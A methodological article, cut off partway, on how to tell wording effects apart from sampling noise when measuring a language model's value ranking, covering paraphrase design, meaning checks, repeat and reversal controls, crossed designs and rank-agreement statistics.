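# Measuring how stable a language model's value ranking is under rewording, and separating wording effects from sampling noise

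## Value rankings and the two reasons they change between askings

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Researchers ask the models questions about values, such as how important honesty is, whether it is worse to break a promise or to let someone come to harm, and whether privacy should give way to safety. They use the answers to compile a value ranking, which orders values or outcomes by how strongly a model's answers favour them. Developers can compare this ranking with the values they tried to train into the model, and safety researchers search it for unintended preferences.

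A model's value ranking can change from one asking to the next for two reasons. The model picks its words partly at random, so two answers to the same question can differ. A change in the question's wording can also shift the answers. Asking each question many times and averaging the answers reduces the random variation but doesn't remove the effect of wording. If honesty drops from first place to second, a researcher who can't separate these causes can't tell whether the model's answers depend on trivial details of phrasing or the study asked too few times.

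### From answers to an order

Every study of value rankings needs a list of things to rank. One list comes from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of ten basic values, which arranges them in a circle so that neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are compatible and opposite values conflict. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses twelve pairs of opposed values from that circle, such as power and universalism. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) uses sixteen values, including truthfulness and privacy, that other researchers had distilled from the published principles of Anthropic and OpenAI. Studies can also rank events. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) ranks 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from the gift of a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth.

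Once the list of values is fixed, the simplest way to rank them is to ask for ratings. The researcher sends the model a prompt (the input text) asking how important one value is from 1 to 10, repeats this for each value, and sorts the values by average rating. Questionnaires for people have long used this method. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, notes that studies commonly keep the human items and only reformat them as prompts. Ratings show how far apart the values are as well as their order. But they don't force the model to choose between values, so it can give every value an 8 or a 9, and a general tendency to agree raises all the ratings at once. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review written for psychologists, cites a study in which models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts.

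A researcher can instead ask the model to put the whole list in order. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used this format to check its own materials. It showed a model seven graded versions of an outcome, shuffled and lettered A to G, and asked for the order from least to most preferable. It kept only the sets for which the reply matched the intended order. This format needs only one reply for a complete ranking, but the ranking doesn't show whether two items nearly tied or were far apart. Some replies also fail to parse (the study had a category for those), and even seven items form 21 pairs, any of which can be reversed.

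Much recent work therefore asks about two items at a time. One reason, given in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), is that human annotators find it less work to compare two texts than to order a whole set. Mazeika and colleagues present two states of the world as option A and option B, ask the model which one it would prefer, and allow only a single letter in reply. For most of their experiments, they send each prompt ten times. They also swap the two options and ask again, then take each state's share of the answers as the probability that the model prefers it. The swap matters because some models keep answering A when they have no clear preference, and averaging over both orders turns those answers into an even split.

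The number of questions needed to compare every pair grows much faster than the number of values. Five values make 10 pairs, 50 make 1,225, and 500 make 124,750. Mazeika and colleagues therefore did not ask about every pair and concentrated on those whose fitted scores were close.

A pile of pairwise results is not yet a ranking. One can sort the items by win rate, as Mahajan and colleagues did for their abstract value comparisons. More often researchers fit a Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every item $i$ has one hidden score $\theta_i$ and that the scores alone settle the odds:

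$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

The probability that the model picks $i$ over $j$ is $i$'s strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, where an item's strength is $e$ raised to its score. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding five to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable, and sorting those scores from high to low gives the ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) describes this procedure for chatbot leaderboards, where the items are the models themselves.

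The Thurstone model, which Mazeika and colleagues use, is similar but assumes that utilities are normally distributed. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the language model favours it. On every asking, the Thurstone model draws a new utility for each outcome from a normal distribution with its own mean and variance, and the outcome with the higher draw is chosen. The probability of being chosen depends on the gap between the two means, divided by the square root of the sum of the two variances. Separate variances allow the language model's answers to be more erratic for some outcomes than for others. The outcomes are ranked by their means.

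Both models assume a single ordering plus noise, and that assumption may be wrong. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on all pairs of 50 items in four tasks. The tasks included choosing the funnier joke and choosing whom a runaway car should hit. If the choices came from a single ordering with equal noise on every item, a model that picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 60% of the time would pick A over C at least 80% of the time. For nearly every combination of model and task, the choices broke this rule by more than such noise allows. They still broke it when the researchers held the prompt and the order of the options fixed.

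A Thurstone model with separate variances can break the same rule without a second ordering, so the test does not exclude that model. But no single ordering can produce a loop in the underlying preferences, and Chawla and colleagues report what appears to be one: gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Their explanation is that a model's answers mix several orderings, each internally consistent. If they are right, a fitted ranking can give a single order to answers that follow several, and part of the variation between askings comes from switching between them.

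Forcing a choice can also create a ranking that a model would not otherwise give. Mahajan and colleagues let 24 models answer that they preferred both options equally or that "it depends". Those two replies made up between 48.2% and 100% of answers to the abstract comparisons, depending on the model. A strict A-or-B rule would have produced a winner in each of those cases, and those winners are presumably the most likely to change when the question is repeated.

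### Where the randomness comes from, and where the wording does

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function known as softmax converts these scores into probabilities. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, gives the standard form, here with slightly lighter notation:

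$$p_\tau(v \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{v'}/\tau)}$$

Here $x$ is all the text so far, including the prompt, $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which researchers can usually set. The software divides every logit by the temperature, raises $e$ to each result, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. It then draws a token at random with those probabilities.

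Suppose a prompt asks for a rating of honesty and the model can give only three replies, with logits of 2 for "8", 1 for "7" and 0 for "9". At temperature 1, the model answers 8 in 67% of askings, 7 in 24% and 9 in 9%. Halving the temperature doubles every gap between the logits, which raises the share of 8s to 87%. At temperature 2, that share falls to 51%. The same reply is most likely at any temperature above zero, but the temperature changes how often the model gives the others. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, each token it samples is added to the text $x$ used to sample the next, so a chance choice of words early in the reasoning can affect the final rating.

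At temperature zero the division no longer works, so the software takes the most probable token every time. This should make the answers identical, but in practice they can still vary. Mahajan and colleagues used deterministic settings throughout. Such settings hide how much more probable the chosen reply was than the alternatives, because a reply with 51% of the probability is chosen every time, just like one with 99%. Ye and colleagues recommend considering both deterministic and non-deterministic settings, and Lin warns that the setting with the steadiest answers may be the least like ordinary use of the model.

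The wording is part of $x$ in the formula, so rewording the prompt changes the logits and therefore the probabilities the answer is drawn from. Temperature acts on the logits after the model has computed them. A repeat, meaning a fresh answer to exactly the same prompt at the same settings, is another draw from the same probabilities.

Sampling noise is the variation among repeats of one identical prompt. A wording effect is a systematic shift in the answers caused by a particular phrasing. Because the phrasing changes the probabilities of the answers, extra repeats only measure the shift more precisely. A ranking has surface invariance if it stays the same when the wording changes and the meaning does not. A perturbation family is a set of wordings meant to ask the same thing. A claim of surface invariance always refers to a particular family, since a ranking that stays the same when the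 punctuation changes may not stay the same when the verb does. Żatuchin separates the sources of variance in the same way. Repeated queries average over sampling noise, while accounting for the variance from phrasing requires a sample of phrasings.

A ranking can be surface invariant even when the wording affects the answers. For example, a phrasing that raises every rating by one point doesn't change the order. Wording can reorder values only through the value-by-wording interaction, which is the part of its effect that raises some values relative to others. In pairwise choices where the model can only answer with the token "A" or "B", the softmax at temperature 1 has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with logits in place of scores. But Bradley-Terry assumes that each outcome keeps the same score across prompts, and a rewording can break this assumption because logits depend on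 the whole prompt.

Wording effects can be large. Lin describes an experiment in which Oh and Demberg changed the labels on two moral options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the preferences reported for GPT models reversed. The same model can also reverse its preferences when the labels stay the same, so sampling noise has to be measured separately, and only the reversals beyond it count as a wording effect.

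### Reliability is not validity

In psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, test-retest reliability is the stability of scores when the same person takes the same test again. Parallel-forms reliability is the consistency of scores across different versions of a test written to measure the same thing. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) applies both concepts to language models, with repeated administrations for the first and prompts of equivalent meaning for the second. Repeating one wording therefore checks a ranking for sampling noise, while a perturbation family, a set of prompts that reword the same question, checks it for wording effects.

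Repeating a question to a model differs in some ways from retesting a person. People remember their earlier answers, so researchers often wait weeks before retesting them. A model carries nothing over into a fresh conversation, so a researcher can collect all the repeats in minutes. Each repeat does need a fresh conversation because, as Lin points out, earlier replies in a session become part of the text that the model continues, which can make later replies consistent for reasons unrelated to values. Repeats collected within minutes also miss changes in the respondent that a human retest would catch. Companies update their models, and Lin notes that GPT-4 in March may differ substantially from GPT-4 in September.

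An ordinary personality test is reliable if it consistently tells people apart, whereas a value ranking has to tell values apart within one model. Ye and colleagues find two approaches in the literature. Some studies treat one model as a population of respondents by varying the prompt, often by assigning it different characters. Others treat it as a single individual whose answers should stay stable under minor changes. The second approach is right for a value ranking, with values taking the place of the people in an ordinary test.

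A ranking is reliable if it stays stable under repeats and rewordings, and valid if it reflects what the researcher means by the model's values. Low reliability limits validity. According to Lin, the correlation between a measure and any outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability, so a reliability of 0.40 caps that correlation at about 0.63. However, high reliability does not guarantee validity. Lin gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows the same maximum reading every time even though that reading is far too low.

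In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted Thurstone rankings for seven language models in each of four domains (religions, animal species, countries and policies). The rankings predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%. Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking.

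A panel of other language models compared the results without knowing which outcome had been promised. The panel judged the work done for the favoured outcome better 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, because simply telling them to try hard improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

This is compatible with reading the rankings as descriptions of what the models choose when asked, but it is evidence against reading them as goals that the models work towards, at least in writing tasks of this kind. The 94.4% figure measures agreement with further choices from the same elicitation procedure. That is closer to a test of internal consistency than a test of rewording, so even the reliability of these rankings is only partly established.

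### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate five values from 1 to 10 under four wordings, P1 to P4, that are meant to ask the same thing. The researcher collects ten answers for each combination of value and wording, or 200 in total. Each of the table's 20 cells shows the mean of its ten ratings. The ratings within each cell have a variance of 1.0 and a standard deviation of one point, so single answers are commonly about a point above or below the cell's mean.

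| Value (invented data) | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | Mean over wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 8.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Harm avoidance | 7.4 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| Fairness | 6.6 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Autonomy | 5.0 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Loyalty | 4.0 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Mean over values | 6.2 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

P1, P2 and P4 all give the same order: honesty, harm avoidance, fairness, autonomy, loyalty. Under P3 the top two swap, with harm avoidance at 7.6 and honesty at 7.4. A study that used only P3 would report that this model ranks harm avoidance above honesty, the opposite of the result under any of the other wordings.

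Every value gets its highest rating under P2, and the average is a full point higher than under P1. The order is the same as under P1, although the raw ratings alone would make the model look inconsistent. Loyalty gains 1.6 points over P1 and honesty only 0.6, so the ratings are closer together under P2.

The swap under P3 could come from chance, wording, or both. Honesty trails harm avoidance by 0.2 points there, while single answers in the table vary by a whole point. If the swap is due to chance, P3 works like the other wordings, and ten fresh ratings per value might well restore the usual order. If the phrasing of P3 favours harm avoidance enough to cause the swap, harm avoidance would still lead after ten thousand repeats. The phrasing may also have narrowed honesty's usual lead of 0.6 to 0.8 points enough for chance to reverse the order.

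## Building a set of rewordings

Nobody can test every way of phrasing a question, so researchers test a few phrasings and generalise from them. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) treats these phrasings as a random sample from the space of all rewordings that keep a prompt's meaning. The researcher has to define that space by naming the parts of the prompt that may vary, such as the instruction or the layout, and the results apply only to that space.

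Studies of robustness to phrasing can vary different things. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) put 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to language models in three prompt styles. One was plain, one began the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and one added a solved example about which animal lives in water. The answers often changed with the style, but the wording of the value question was the same in all three, so the finding concerns how the prompt sets up the reply. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) reworded the questions in multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning but kept the answer options unchanged. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026)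 reworded parts of patient descriptions but not the instruction.

It therefore helps to write down the claim before writing any of the wordings. For example, testing the claim "These five values keep their order when the instruction is reworded in neutral English" requires paraphrases of the instruction, but not slang, German or a new job for the model. A study that leaves those out can't support a claim about them.

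### Where a change stops being one of surface

The table lists kinds of change to one question, "How important is it to be honest with people? Answer from 1 (not important) to 10 (extremely important)", roughly from smallest to largest. The examples are invented.

| Kind of change | Example | What else it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "with people" becomes "with others" | Strength or breadth, as when "essential" replaces "important" |
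| Syntax | "How important is being honest with people?" | Emphasis |
| Instruction paraphrase | "Reply with a number between 1 and 10" | How the model sets out its reply |
| Tone | "Quick one: how important is it to be honest with people?" | The apparent age or expertise of the asker |
| Persona | "I'm a nurse on nights. How important is it to be honest with people?" | Who is asking and why |
| Translation | The question in German, or in English after a trip through German | The sense of the value word |
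| Task context | "You handle complaints for a bank. How important is it to be honest with people?" | The situation that the answer is about |

Published collections cover much of this range. *Say It Another Way* (2025) uses five types of rewording, from swapped prepositions and synonyms to changes of tone and dialect. *perturber* (2026), a software service that generates prompt variants, offers five registers (formal, casual, academic, legal and child). It can also translate a prompt into another language and back. According to its documentation, the text drifts further from the original when the other language is more distant.

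A rewording is more than a surface change if it gives a sensible respondent a reason to answer differently. A casual tone doesn't do this, but setting the conversation at a bank's complaints desk does, since confidentiality might reasonably matter more there than in general conversation. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) cites a study by Trhlik and colleagues in which a new deployment context changed the rates at which models traded outcomes by a median factor of 2.47. That effect is large, but it isn't in itself a failure of surface invariance.

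Adding a persona can change a question's style or its meaning. Rewriting the question in a nurse's voice changes mostly style, unless the text also reveals facts that bear on the answer, but telling the model to answer as a nurse changes whose values the question is about.

*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) gives a rule for doubtful cases that researchers can apply before seeing any data. If the reported result names a setting, as in "two-shot accuracy" (accuracy with two solved examples in the prompt), the setting is a protocol, and researchers analyse each version of it separately. If the result doesn't name the setting and any version could replace another, the versions are replicates, and researchers average over them. Under this rule, wording and option order are replicates. Context is a protocol when the result names it, as in "the model's ranking when it works for a bank".

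Averaging over a protocol can hide a reversal. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Li and Ni found that Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no examples in the prompt, but Qwen2-1.5B led by 16.6 points with two examples. The average of the two settings puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points. Li and Ni treat doubtful settings as protocols because doing so when the settings agree only loses some statistical power. Their rule depends on reporting habits, and a researcher could turn a protocol into a replicate by leaving it out of the description. The requirement that the versions be interchangeable guards against this.

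Results need to be reported separately for each kind of rewording, because pooling them can mislead even when every change keeps the meaning. *AgentDiff* (2026), a study of models that carry out tasks in several steps, separates rewrites of content words and whole questions from changes to order, layout or irrelevant context. All of its changes preserve the correct answer, but the rewrites made the models' behaviour diverge more deeply than the other changes did. A family with nine layout changes and one paraphrase would make a ranking look steadier than a family with the reverse mix.

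### Writing the candidates

Four things must stay fixed while the wording varies: the permitted answers, the direction of the question, the scale with its labels, and the inserted content, such as the name or definition of each value. A rewording can easily reverse the direction. "Which matters less?" asks for the same information as "Which matters more?", but a model that misreads it will return a reversed ranking. Lunardi and colleagues told the model that wrote their paraphrases to avoid negations. *perturber* has a separate category for rewordings that use negation and keep the meaning, because models often handle negation badly. Such rewordings are worth testing separately, so that comprehension errors don't count as changes of value.

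Option order and labels need to be balanced across the wordings. Suppose one wording always lists honesty as option A and another always lists it as option B. A model that favours the letter A will seem to prefer honesty under the first wording only, and this bias will look like a wording effect. Li and Ni avoid this by combining each of four instruction wordings with each of four option orders, for 16 configurations. Shen and colleagues varied order and labels separately, first reversing which label went with which answer and then replacing the letters with other symbols, such as 0 to 3. Both changes affected the answers even after averaging over prompt styles. Models that were sensitive to prompt style also tended to be sensitive to the options, with a correlation of 0.93 in sampled written answers. A model likely to show wording effects is therefore also likely to produce false ones if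 the options are unbalanced.

How a study reads the model's answers can also create false wording effects. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on question sets that have correct answers. When they scored Gemma-2 on one set by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged whether its replies matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Value questions have no correct answers, but the same problem can arise when software extracts a rating or a letter. Shen and colleagues found that some models put more probability on the letter "A" with a space before it than on "A" alone, and reading the wrong one could change the recorded answer for over half of the questions. A study should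 use the same extraction rule for every wording and report how often the rule fails for each.

With these constraints in place, a language model can draft the candidate rewordings. Lunardi and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for five paraphrases of each question and obtained more than 264,000. Free paraphrasing is quick, but it mixes several kinds of change in each sentence. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) instead uses a prompt that defines one alteration, such as a particular syntactic change, and asks for only that alteration. If the answers change, the researcher then knows which kind of rewording caused it.

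### Checking that the meaning survived

Two candidate rewordings of the honesty question show what a check has to catch:

- Acceptable: "On a scale from 1 (not important) to 10 (extremely important), how important is being honest with people?"
- Silently different: "How important is it never to lie to people? Answer from 1 (not important) to 10 (extremely important)."

Someone who cares a lot about honesty may still approve of a white lie, and so would rate the second version lower. That version also leaves out parts of honesty other than lying, such as admitting a mistake. Because the change affects only honesty, it could push honesty below harm avoidance, which would look exactly like a value-by-wording interaction in the data.

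Human judgment is the most direct check on a rewording, provided that annotators are asked the right question. The annotators for *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) judged whether two formulations "ask the exact same thing", so that either could replace the other without changing the desired answer. Over 1,072 pairs, they agreed with the study's automatic filter 96.9% to 98.0% of the time, depending on the question set. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), native speakers judged meaning and naturalness separately and were told not to reject a paraphrase merely for its style. If the two are judged together, an awkward paraphrase that keeps the meaning can get the same mark as a fluent one that changes it.

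Those studies used mostly factual material, and rewordings are harder to check when they involve values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports a check of 202 paraphrased scenarios involving value trade-offs. Two trained annotators also judged whether each scenario still suited its intended value. Their agreement on whether the scenarios were believable was 0.603 on Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. A value study needs an explicit question about whether the value is preserved, such as "Could someone reasonably rate this value differently in the two versions?"

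Automatic checks let researchers screen far more candidates. One common method turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.93 between its prompt variants, above the usual threshold of 0.80. But embeddings respond strongly to topic, so "be honest" and "never lie" can score as similar even if they differ in meaning. An average over all pairs can also hide one bad paraphrase. The study also used three language models and human raters to check the variants, and the raters' agreement on whether the variants set the same task reached a kappa of 0.78.

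*The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) accepts a paraphrase only if its embedding similarity to the original is at least 0.7 and a second model's estimate of whether the two sentences contradict each other is below 0.8 in both directions. This filter would catch an outright reversal, but it would probably accept "never lie" as a paraphrase of "be honest" because the two don't contradict each other.

A stricter option is to keep a paraphrase only if several independent models all accept it, as in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026). That study also repeated its analysis under different filters, which left between 4.37 and 8.44 paraphrases per question on average, and found similar instability each time. If altered meanings had caused the instability, stricter filtering should have reduced it. (Its human check lists the same numbers of pairs for three question sets as *Revealing what benchmark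 scores hide*, so the two may not be independent confirmations.)

A model's answers are a poor guide to whether a paraphrase is good. Lunardi and colleagues counted the different answers a model gave to a question as they added paraphrases, and took the steady rise as a sign that the paraphrases varied the language while keeping the meaning. But this count can never fall as paraphrases are added, so it would rise or stay level even if the paraphrases were bad. Average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, which suggests the two were equally difficult but doesn't show that either matched the original. Lunardi and colleagues call for further manual checks.

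If a researcher drops a wording because it gives an odd ranking, the model's values will look more stable than they are. The checkers should therefore judge the paraphrases without seeing any answers, and the researcher should finalize the list of wordings before the main run.

The set must also exclude near-duplicates. If eight of ten wordings differ only by a comma, they will mostly produce matching rankings and raise the average agreement, even though the set contains only about three distinct wordings. A simple way to find near-duplicates is to measure the proportion of words that two versions share. A good pair shares few words but has the same meaning, so *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports both word overlap and similarity of meaning.

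### A repeat and a reversal

The results of a rewording test are easier to interpret if the test also includes an identical repeat of the original prompt, with the same number of answers. The repeat shows how much change to expect if wording has no effect. If 5% of answers change on the repeat and 6% change on a paraphrase, the paraphrase has had little effect.

The other is a meaning reversal, in which the researcher changes something that ought to alter the answer. Shen and colleagues point out that a scoring method that always gives every option the same probability would be perfectly stable under any rewording but would carry no information about values. A model that always picks A is nearly as uninformative. Stability under paraphrase is therefore informative only if the same procedure also detects a real change in meaning.

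The simplest reversal in a pairwise test is to ask which of two values matters less instead of which matters more. The model should then pick the other value. For longer scenarios, the researcher can reverse a fact that favours one side. Shen and colleagues made a milder change by adding a country to the prompt, then checked whether the answers moved towards those of that country's survey respondents. The answers did so for almost every model and scoring method, though for some models, including Llama-3.1-70B, the written answers moved little.

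A reversal should change about as much text as the paraphrases do, and in the same part of the prompt. Rewriting the whole scenario would change the answer even in a test that is not sensitive enough to detect a smaller change.

### The clinical-decisions study

Chandak and colleagues used both controls in a study of medical dilemmas. A language model drafted the cases from examples in the medical literature, each with a patient's story and two defensible recommendations. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts, rejected 60 and edited 24 of the 50 that they kept. Every recommendation carries a tag for each of four values (autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice): +1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it is neutral. Beneficence means acting in the patient's interest, and nonmaleficence means avoiding harm. The researchers asked 12 models for a recommendation on every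 case, ten times each at temperature 1, and fitted

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \sum_v w_v\,\Delta_{i,v}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers that chose the first recommendation in case $i$, and $\Delta_{i,v}$ is that recommendation's tag for value $v$ minus the tag of the alternative. A large weight $w_v$ means that the model tends to choose whatever promotes $v$, so sorting the weights gives a value ranking. The models were very consistent across repeats. In the median model, 82% of cases drew the same recommendation in at least nine of ten answers.

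To find out whether this consistency depended on the phrasing, the researchers tested three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). They used GPT-5.2 to split each story into a neutral scaffold and one phrase for each value at stake. For each phrase, they generated ten paraphrases at five intensities, from 20% to 100% of the words changed, and put each paraphrase back into the story with the other value phrases unchanged. The repeat control was the original story. The reversed control flipped the ethical direction of a phrase, so that a patient who had preferred treatment A now preferred treatment B.

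Each model answered every version ten times. Chandak and colleagues used the majority recommendation from the repeat trials as the baseline, excluded ties, and defined the flip rate as the share of answers that differed from that majority. The mean flip rate was 3% for the repeats, below 9% at every paraphrase intensity, and 23% for the reversals.

The models responded much more to the meaning of the phrases than to their wording (p < 10⁻¹⁸ for the difference between reversals and paraphrases). The 23% flip rate for reversals is still modest, because the rest of the scaffold stays the same and the reversed phrase often doesn't decide the case. The extra flips from paraphrasing, up to almost six points above the repeats, should be compared with the 20 extra points from reversal.

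Chandak and colleagues also describe the paraphrase flip rates as "statistically indistinguishable" from the repeats, based on a Mann-Whitney test (p = 0.58). This test ranks all the flip rates and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. A p-value of 0.58 means that the test did not detect such a tendency, but it does not show that there is none. The test is also poorly suited to detecting the kind of change that matters most here. Because the models are so consistent, most flip rates are presumably zero in both groups. If a few paraphrases completely reversed a recommendation, the mean would rise by several points, but most of the ranks would stay the same.

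Another result in the same study suggests that paraphrasing has a small effect. The flip rate rose with paraphrase intensity (Spearman's rank correlation 0.046, p = 0.002). The correlation accounts for less than 0.3% of the variance, but a trend with intensity would be hard to explain if paraphrases acted exactly like repeats. The case counts imply 157 value phrases, and so about 4,700 combinations of paraphrase and model, and the reported p-value is roughly what that many independent observations would give. These combinations all come from 50 cases, so they aren't independent, and the evidence for a trend is weaker than the p-value implies.

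The cause of the trend, if it is real, is also unclear. Chandak and colleagues do not describe checking that the paraphrases kept their meaning, and a phrase with every word replaced is more likely to have changed meaning than one with a fifth of its words replaced.

The baseline adds a bias in the other direction. The majority is calculated from the repeat trials themselves, so those trials agree with it more than fresh ones would. If a model picks one recommendation 70% of the time under every wording, its flip rate would be about 26% in the ten repeat trials and about 32% in ten more trials of the identical prompt. That difference would look like a wording effect even though the wording hadn't changed. The bias is much smaller when answers are almost deterministic, as most were here, and a separate batch of repeats would remove it.

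So the data neither refute nor show that paraphrases and repeats are equivalent. To show equivalence, we would need to fix a margin in advance, such as two extra flips per hundred answers, and find that the interval for the difference lies wholly inside it. The data do support the narrower conclusion that rewording these phrases changed far fewer recommendations than reversing them did.

Flip rates also don't show whether the ranking of the four values is stable. A mean rise of six points could come from slightly noisier answers in every case or from a complete change in 3 cases out of 50, and these could affect the weights differently. The ranking did depend on how the cases were tagged. When physicians re-tagged them and the researchers refitted the weights to the same decisions, only 2 of the 12 models kept the same full order.

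### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design, the model rates every value under every wording, as in the previous section's invented table of five values and four wordings. In a nested design, each value has its own wordings. Nesting happens easily, because a paraphrase of "be honest with people" can't serve as a paraphrase of "stand by your friends".

In that table, harm avoidance leads fairness under all four wordings. But if harm avoidance had been rated only under P1, where it scored 7.4, and fairness only under P2, where it scored 7.6, fairness would have come out ahead because P2 raises every rating. This effect is visible in the crossed table's column means, which a nested study doesn't have.

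In symbols, a crossed design describes answer $r$ about value $v$ under wording $w$ as

$$X_{vwr} = \mu + \alpha_v + \beta_w + (\alpha\beta)_{vw} + \varepsilon_{vwr}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_v$ the value's own level, $\beta_w$ the shift that a wording gives to all values, $(\alpha\beta)_{vw}$ the value-by-wording interaction, and $\varepsilon_{vwr}$ sampling noise. In a nested design, each wording occurs with only one value, so $\beta_w$ and $(\alpha\beta)_{vw}$ merge into a single term. No amount of data can then separate a harmless shift in all ratings from the interaction that reorders them. The shared shift, which would cancel out of every comparison in a crossed design, becomes an error in the ranking.

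The paraphrases in the clinical study are nested, since each belongs to one phrase of one case. Chandak and colleagues can therefore estimate how much rewording matters within cases, but not whether some style of wording pushes all cases in one direction. The intensity levels are crossed with the cases, so they can test for a trend with intensity.

Templates with a slot for the value name, such as "How important is ___?", give a crossed design, but they vary only the wording around the value and not its description. To claim stability under both kinds of rewording, researchers can cross a set of templates with the values, add a smaller nested set of paraphrased descriptions, and analyse that set separately.

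A crossed design still needs repeated answers for each combination. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crosses people, models, prompt templates, answer formats and views of the data, with one observation per combination, so the highest-order interaction can't be separated from residual error. A study of rewording with one answer per value and wording would likewise be unable to separate the value-by-wording interaction from sampling noise, which is the separation it most needs to make.

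Repeating one wording is no substitute for testing several. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) proposes scoring each of 210 responses under three phrasings of the scoring instruction. It also includes a simulated judge whose scores depend on the phrasing but never vary when the phrasing stays the same, so repeats alone would not reveal the effect of wording.

A grid of wordings also provides less independent evidence than the same number of separately drawn prompts. Combining four instructions with four option orders makes 16 prompts, but these still include only four different instructions. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) used 36 prompt wrappers from a six-by-six grid. The reliability coefficient was 0.629 when the wrappers were treated as 36 separate draws, and 0.257 when the analysis accounted for the grid.

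A study can't show how its results depend on a factor it never varies. Hung crossed eight models with 15 outcomes and five ways of eliciting a preference, such as forced choices and direct questions about exchange rates, and collected five replicates in each cell. Hung also planned to vary deployment context and rewording, but the study as run used only one level of each. A difference between two of the five methods could therefore come partly from how each was phrased.

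If a model refuses mostly under one wording, or mostly for one value, the remaining answers no longer allow a comparison of every value under the same wordings, which crossing was meant to provide. In Hung's study, the direct question about exchange rates produced usable answers 71.9% of the time, against 92.3% for a method that graded intensity in words. Three models returned too few scores to stay in the balanced analysis.

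## Measuring agreement between rankings

A crossed study produces one ranking of the same values for each wording, and the researcher then needs a measure of how closely those rankings agree. Many measures exist, and they can give very different results. In the invented table of five values and four wordings, the order was the same under P1, P2 and P4, but harm avoidance ranked above honesty under P3. The agreement between P1 and P3 can be 0, 0.8, 0.9 or 1, depending on the measure.

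### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's rho measures how far the values move between two rankings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of values and $d_i$ is the difference between value $i$'s positions in the two rankings. Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give 0 on average. Between P1 and P3, only honesty and harm avoidance move, each by one place. The squared differences add to 2, so rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

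Kendall's tau counts pairs of values. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same value ahead and discordant if they don't. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

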